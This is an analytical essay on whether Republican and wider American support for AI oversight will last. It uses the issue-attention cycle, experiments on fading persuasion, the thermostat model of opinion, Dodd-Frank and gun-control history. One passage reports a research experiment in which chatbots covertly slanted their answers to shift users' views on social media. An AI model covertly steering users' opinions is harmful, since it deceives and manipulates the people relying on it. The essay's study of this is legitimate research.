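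Existing polls suggest that support for oversight shrinks as people are asked to give up more, as it did among Republicans when Napolitan News Service mentioned Chinese leadership in AI. A September Politico poll asked about a more drastic measure, a pause in development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 44% of Trump voters thought AI was advanced enough to justify a pause, while 40% wanted to keep building for the benefits. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Yet 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, so many who saw that danger still did not favor a pause.

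### The attention cycle

Public attention to most problems rises and falls regardless of whether anyone solves them. The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in 1972, and Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided it into five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed about a problem, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
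3. People realize that a solution would cost a lot and take something away from groups that benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the subject, and another problem usually takes its place.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt a minority much more than the majority, if the arrangements causing it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting or had stopped being so. The first two conditions fit AI well so far. The third does not, because AI companies keep releasing systems that make news, so attention to AI may revive more often than attention to, say, poor public transport. Most of the problems Downs used as examples had already become less severe by the time the public noticed them,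 whereas the danger from AI could grow while people lose interest.

Navigator Research polls Americans on which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose rising prices, 44% the economy and 41% healthcare. Ten of the 14 points came after August, when AI executives were calling for a slowdown, Trump was calling the danger a hoax and candidates were advertising against data centers. This looks like Downs's second stage, and the attention could fade now that the campaign is over. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's essay, points out that economic conditions are a perennial concern in Gallup's surveys, while most other issues come and go.

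Attention to AI tripled in those ten months, but the share who wanted more regulation rose by only six points. Demand for regulation may therefore last even if attention fades. In that case, most Republicans would still tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but few would notice whether their senators had acted.

Opinion on gun laws shows what happens when an event raises support as well as attention. Gallup has asked for decades whether laws on gun sales should be stricter. The table shows the share who said yes around three school shootings.

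| Shooting | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtown, December 2012 | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 49% (September 2013) |
| Parkland, February 2018 | 60% (October 2017) | 67% (March 2018) | 61% (October 2018) |
| Uvalde, May 2022 | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 57% (October 2022) |

Each time, more than half of the increase had disappeared within nine months. The reading before Parkland was probably higher than usual, because a gunman had killed 58 people in Las Vegas days earlier. Demand for stricter nuclear rules after Three Mile Island also faded, though more slowly. Support can also decline without any particular event. In 1990, 78% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws, but over the next two decades that share fell below half.

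Programs that legislators create during a surge of public attention can outlast it. Downs argued that such programs, and the agencies created with them, almost always persist, and he cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty in the 1960s. But the office itself did not last. President Nixon began to dismantle it in 1973, and Congress abolished its successor in 1981. Several of its programs, including Head Start for young children, moved to other departments and still exist.

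Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had one decade of especially high activity, during the peak of public concern or just after it. For example, two-thirds of the changes in environmental organizations came in the 1970s. In the five areas where activity was clearly higher after the peak than before, it was 66% higher on average. Government was growing throughout the period, which accounts for some of that increase, but the pattern still supports the view that a burst of attention can permanently raise government activity, even after the public has moved on.

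### How fast persuasion fades

Good arguments may not keep support high, because the effects of persuasion fade quickly in experiments. Three experiments from 2026 with chatbots and human persuaders measured people's views again after a delay. The warning about job losses that Battiston and colleagues tested had also stopped working about two months later.

| What researchers tried to change | Time until the later measurement | Share of the effect left |
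|---|---|---|
| Attitudes on an issue, in conversation with an AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Attitudes on an issue, in conversation with a human | 5 to 10 months | 5% |
| Warmth toward the other political party, in one chat | 1 week | 21% |
| Views on social media, through slanted chatbot answers | 9 weeks after the slant ended | 18% |

The first two rows come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose researchers contacted 2,782 people again in September. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), most of the increase in warmth toward opposing partisans had disappeared after a week, and what remained was concentrated among the more extreme partisans.

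In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), chatbots argued that social media was good for mental health whenever users in one group raised the subject. While the chatbots were slanted, these users' views were 0.17 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) closer to the chatbots' position than the views of users who got a balanced account. By week 11 the difference had shrunk by more than half, and at the final survey it was too small to distinguish from zero.

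Republican support for AI oversight can last even after the effect of a message fades. Republican majorities for regulating AI go back to 2023, so no advertisement or news story from 2026 created that baseline. A campaign can probably raise support by a few points for a few weeks, which matters if Congress votes in those weeks.

### The thermostat

Passing a law may itself reduce support for regulation. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people judge policy the way a thermostat responds to a room. They ask for more when there is less than they want, and stop asking once they have enough. In symbols,

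*R* = *P\** − *P*

where *R* is the demand for more policy, *P\** is the level the public prefers and *P* is the current level. Demand therefore changes when either the preference or the policy changes:

Δ*R* = Δ*P\** − Δ*P*

To test this, Wlezien used surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defense and five social areas. He measured demand by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share. Nobody had measured the preferred level directly, so for defense he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. As the model predicts, demand for more spending on both defense and the social programs fell after Congress appropriated more money and rose after it cut back.

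To see how it could work for AI, suppose the strictness of the rules runs from 0 to 100 and is now 20. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Voter | Preferred level | Demand now (rules at 20) | Demand after a moderate law (50) | Demand after a strict law (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation skeptic | 40 | +20 | −10 | −30 |
| Typical voter | 55 | +35 | +5 | −15 |
| Strong supporter of rules | 75 | +55 | +25 | +5 |

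Today all three tell a pollster there is too little AI regulation. After the moderate law passes, the skeptic says there is too much, although her preference hasn't changed. A journalist might report that Republicans have turned against AI oversight.

But people who want less regulation don't necessarily want repeal. If the skeptic judges a policy by how far it is from her preferred level, the moderate law is 10 away and the old rules were 20 away, so she would rather keep the law. The strict law is 30 away, so she would rather go back to the old rules. In this example she prefers any law weaker than 60 to the old rules. To find out whether support has survived, pollsters should therefore ask people whether they would keep the law, as well as whether they want more or less regulation.

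Support that comes from fear may not last. Suppose a frightening incident raises the skeptic's preferred level of regulation to 55, and Congress then passes the moderate law. At first she still wants slightly more regulation. When her fear fades and her preference returns to 40, she says there is too much, and she may start listening to people who want to weaken the law.

The model works only if people notice the policy. Wlezien expected it to work where policy is clearly defined and salient, and thought that in some areas the public might not respond at all. Congress sets the defense budget every year as a dollar figure that newspapers report. A rule about testing AI models has no such figure, and many voters might not learn that it exists. Demand could then stay high for years after a law passes because voters haven't heard of it, and this would look like durable support.

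### After the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis. It is a fair comparison for an AI law. At first glance, Americans responded to it by wanting less regulation. The share who told Gallup that government regulated business too much rose from 38% in 2008 to 50% in 2011.

But the timing doesn't fit, because the share had already reached 45% in September 2009, ten months before the Act. *The Public Is a Thermostat*, a June 2010 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, was already discussing why the public had moved right, and compared the thermostat explanation with others such as a bad economy and better Republican messaging. Soon after the signing, Gallup found that 61% of Americans approved of the financial reform, far more than approved of Obama's health care law. So people could be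 turning against regulation in general while supporting the new rules for banks.

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) explain the timing better in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*. On issues that divide the parties, they find an "implied" thermostat, in which people assume what the government's policies will be based on which party is in control, and respond to that. On the smaller number of issues that divide people along other lines, party control gives no useful clue to policy, and opinion doesn't follow this pattern. If AI oversight has become partisan by the time a Democrat becomes president, it could lose Republican support simply because of the change in party. Otherwise, a change of president may make little difference.

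People can also come to value a law when someone threatens to take it away. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, had a favorable rating of 43% in November 2016 in surveys by KFF, a health policy research group. The rating reached 52% in August 2017, after Republicans in Congress had spent months trying to repeal the law. The thermostat model would also predict this, since a threatened cut makes people notice what they would lose.

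Dodd-Frank's supporters didn't mobilize like that when Congress loosened the Act in 2018. Legislators from both parties voted to raise the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The change was technical, and most Americans had stopped paying attention to bank supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed five years later. An AI testing law would be just as easy to weaken quietly, for example by raising the computing power threshold for testing.

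### Background checks and the voters who care most

Background checks for gun buyers are the hardest case for anyone who trusts the polls on AI. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run them but exempts private sellers, including many at gun shows. In January 2013, 91% of Americans told Gallup they wanted checks on all gun sales. Support had been high for years and has stayed high since, despite counterarguments.

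In April 2013, four months after the Newtown school shooting, the Senate voted on a compromise by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican with a good rating from the National Rifle Association (NRA). It would have extended background checks to gun shows and internet sales, while exempting transfers between relatives and friends. It got 54 votes, four of them from Republicans, but needed 60.

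Part of the reason is that more people supported the idea than the bill. After the vote, 65% of Americans told Gallup that the Senate should have passed the measure, compared with the 91% who had wanted universal checks in January. Pew found that 47% were disappointed or angry about the result and 39% were relieved or very happy. In later state ballot measures, background checks won 59% in Washington in 2014, barely passed in Nevada in 2016, and lost in Maine that year with 48%. A proposal that polled at around 90% could fall below half once it had a text, a price and an opposing campaign. The AI testing bill that 72% of Republicans supported in June has had none of these.

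The other reason is how strongly people feel. In January 2013 Pew found that about a quarter of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group that takes a position on gun policy, compared with about one in twenty of those who put gun control first. The foreign policy scholar James Lindsay argued in *New Apathy* (2000) that politicians care less about what most people think than about how strongly people feel, so a vocal minority can outweigh a quiet majority.

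A small minority can outweigh a large majority if its members are much more likely to vote on the issue. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 900 support background checks and 100 oppose them. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who opposes the checks loses 18 votes. If 25% of the opponents would, a legislator who supports them loses 25. At nine-to-one support, a legislator loses more votes by supporting the checks than by opposing them if opponents are more than nine times as likely as supporters to change their vote. Republicans supported the AI testing bill by about five to one (72% to 14%), so its opponents would need to be only slightly more than five times as likely.

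In March 2013, Colorado's legislators passed universal background checks and a limit on the size of ammunition magazines. That September, voters recalled two Democratic state senators who had supported the laws, including the senate president. Turnout was low, which gave the angriest voters more influence.

Opponents of AI testing have plenty of money but no membership comparable to gun owners, who have something of their own to lose and whom the NRA had spent decades organizing. AI's keenest users might have the most to lose from regulation, but Navigator found that 62% of frequent users and 57% of those who love the technology wanted more of it. That is only partly reassuring, because most gun owners also supported background checks in 2013, and the organized minority won anyway. For now, the Americans angriest about AI mostly want it restricted, but many of them are fighting data centers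 and have no particular interest in testing models.

Congress finally passed a gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. The law added checks on juvenile records for buyers under 21 and clarified which sellers need a license, but it did not require checks on all private sales, which large majorities had supported.
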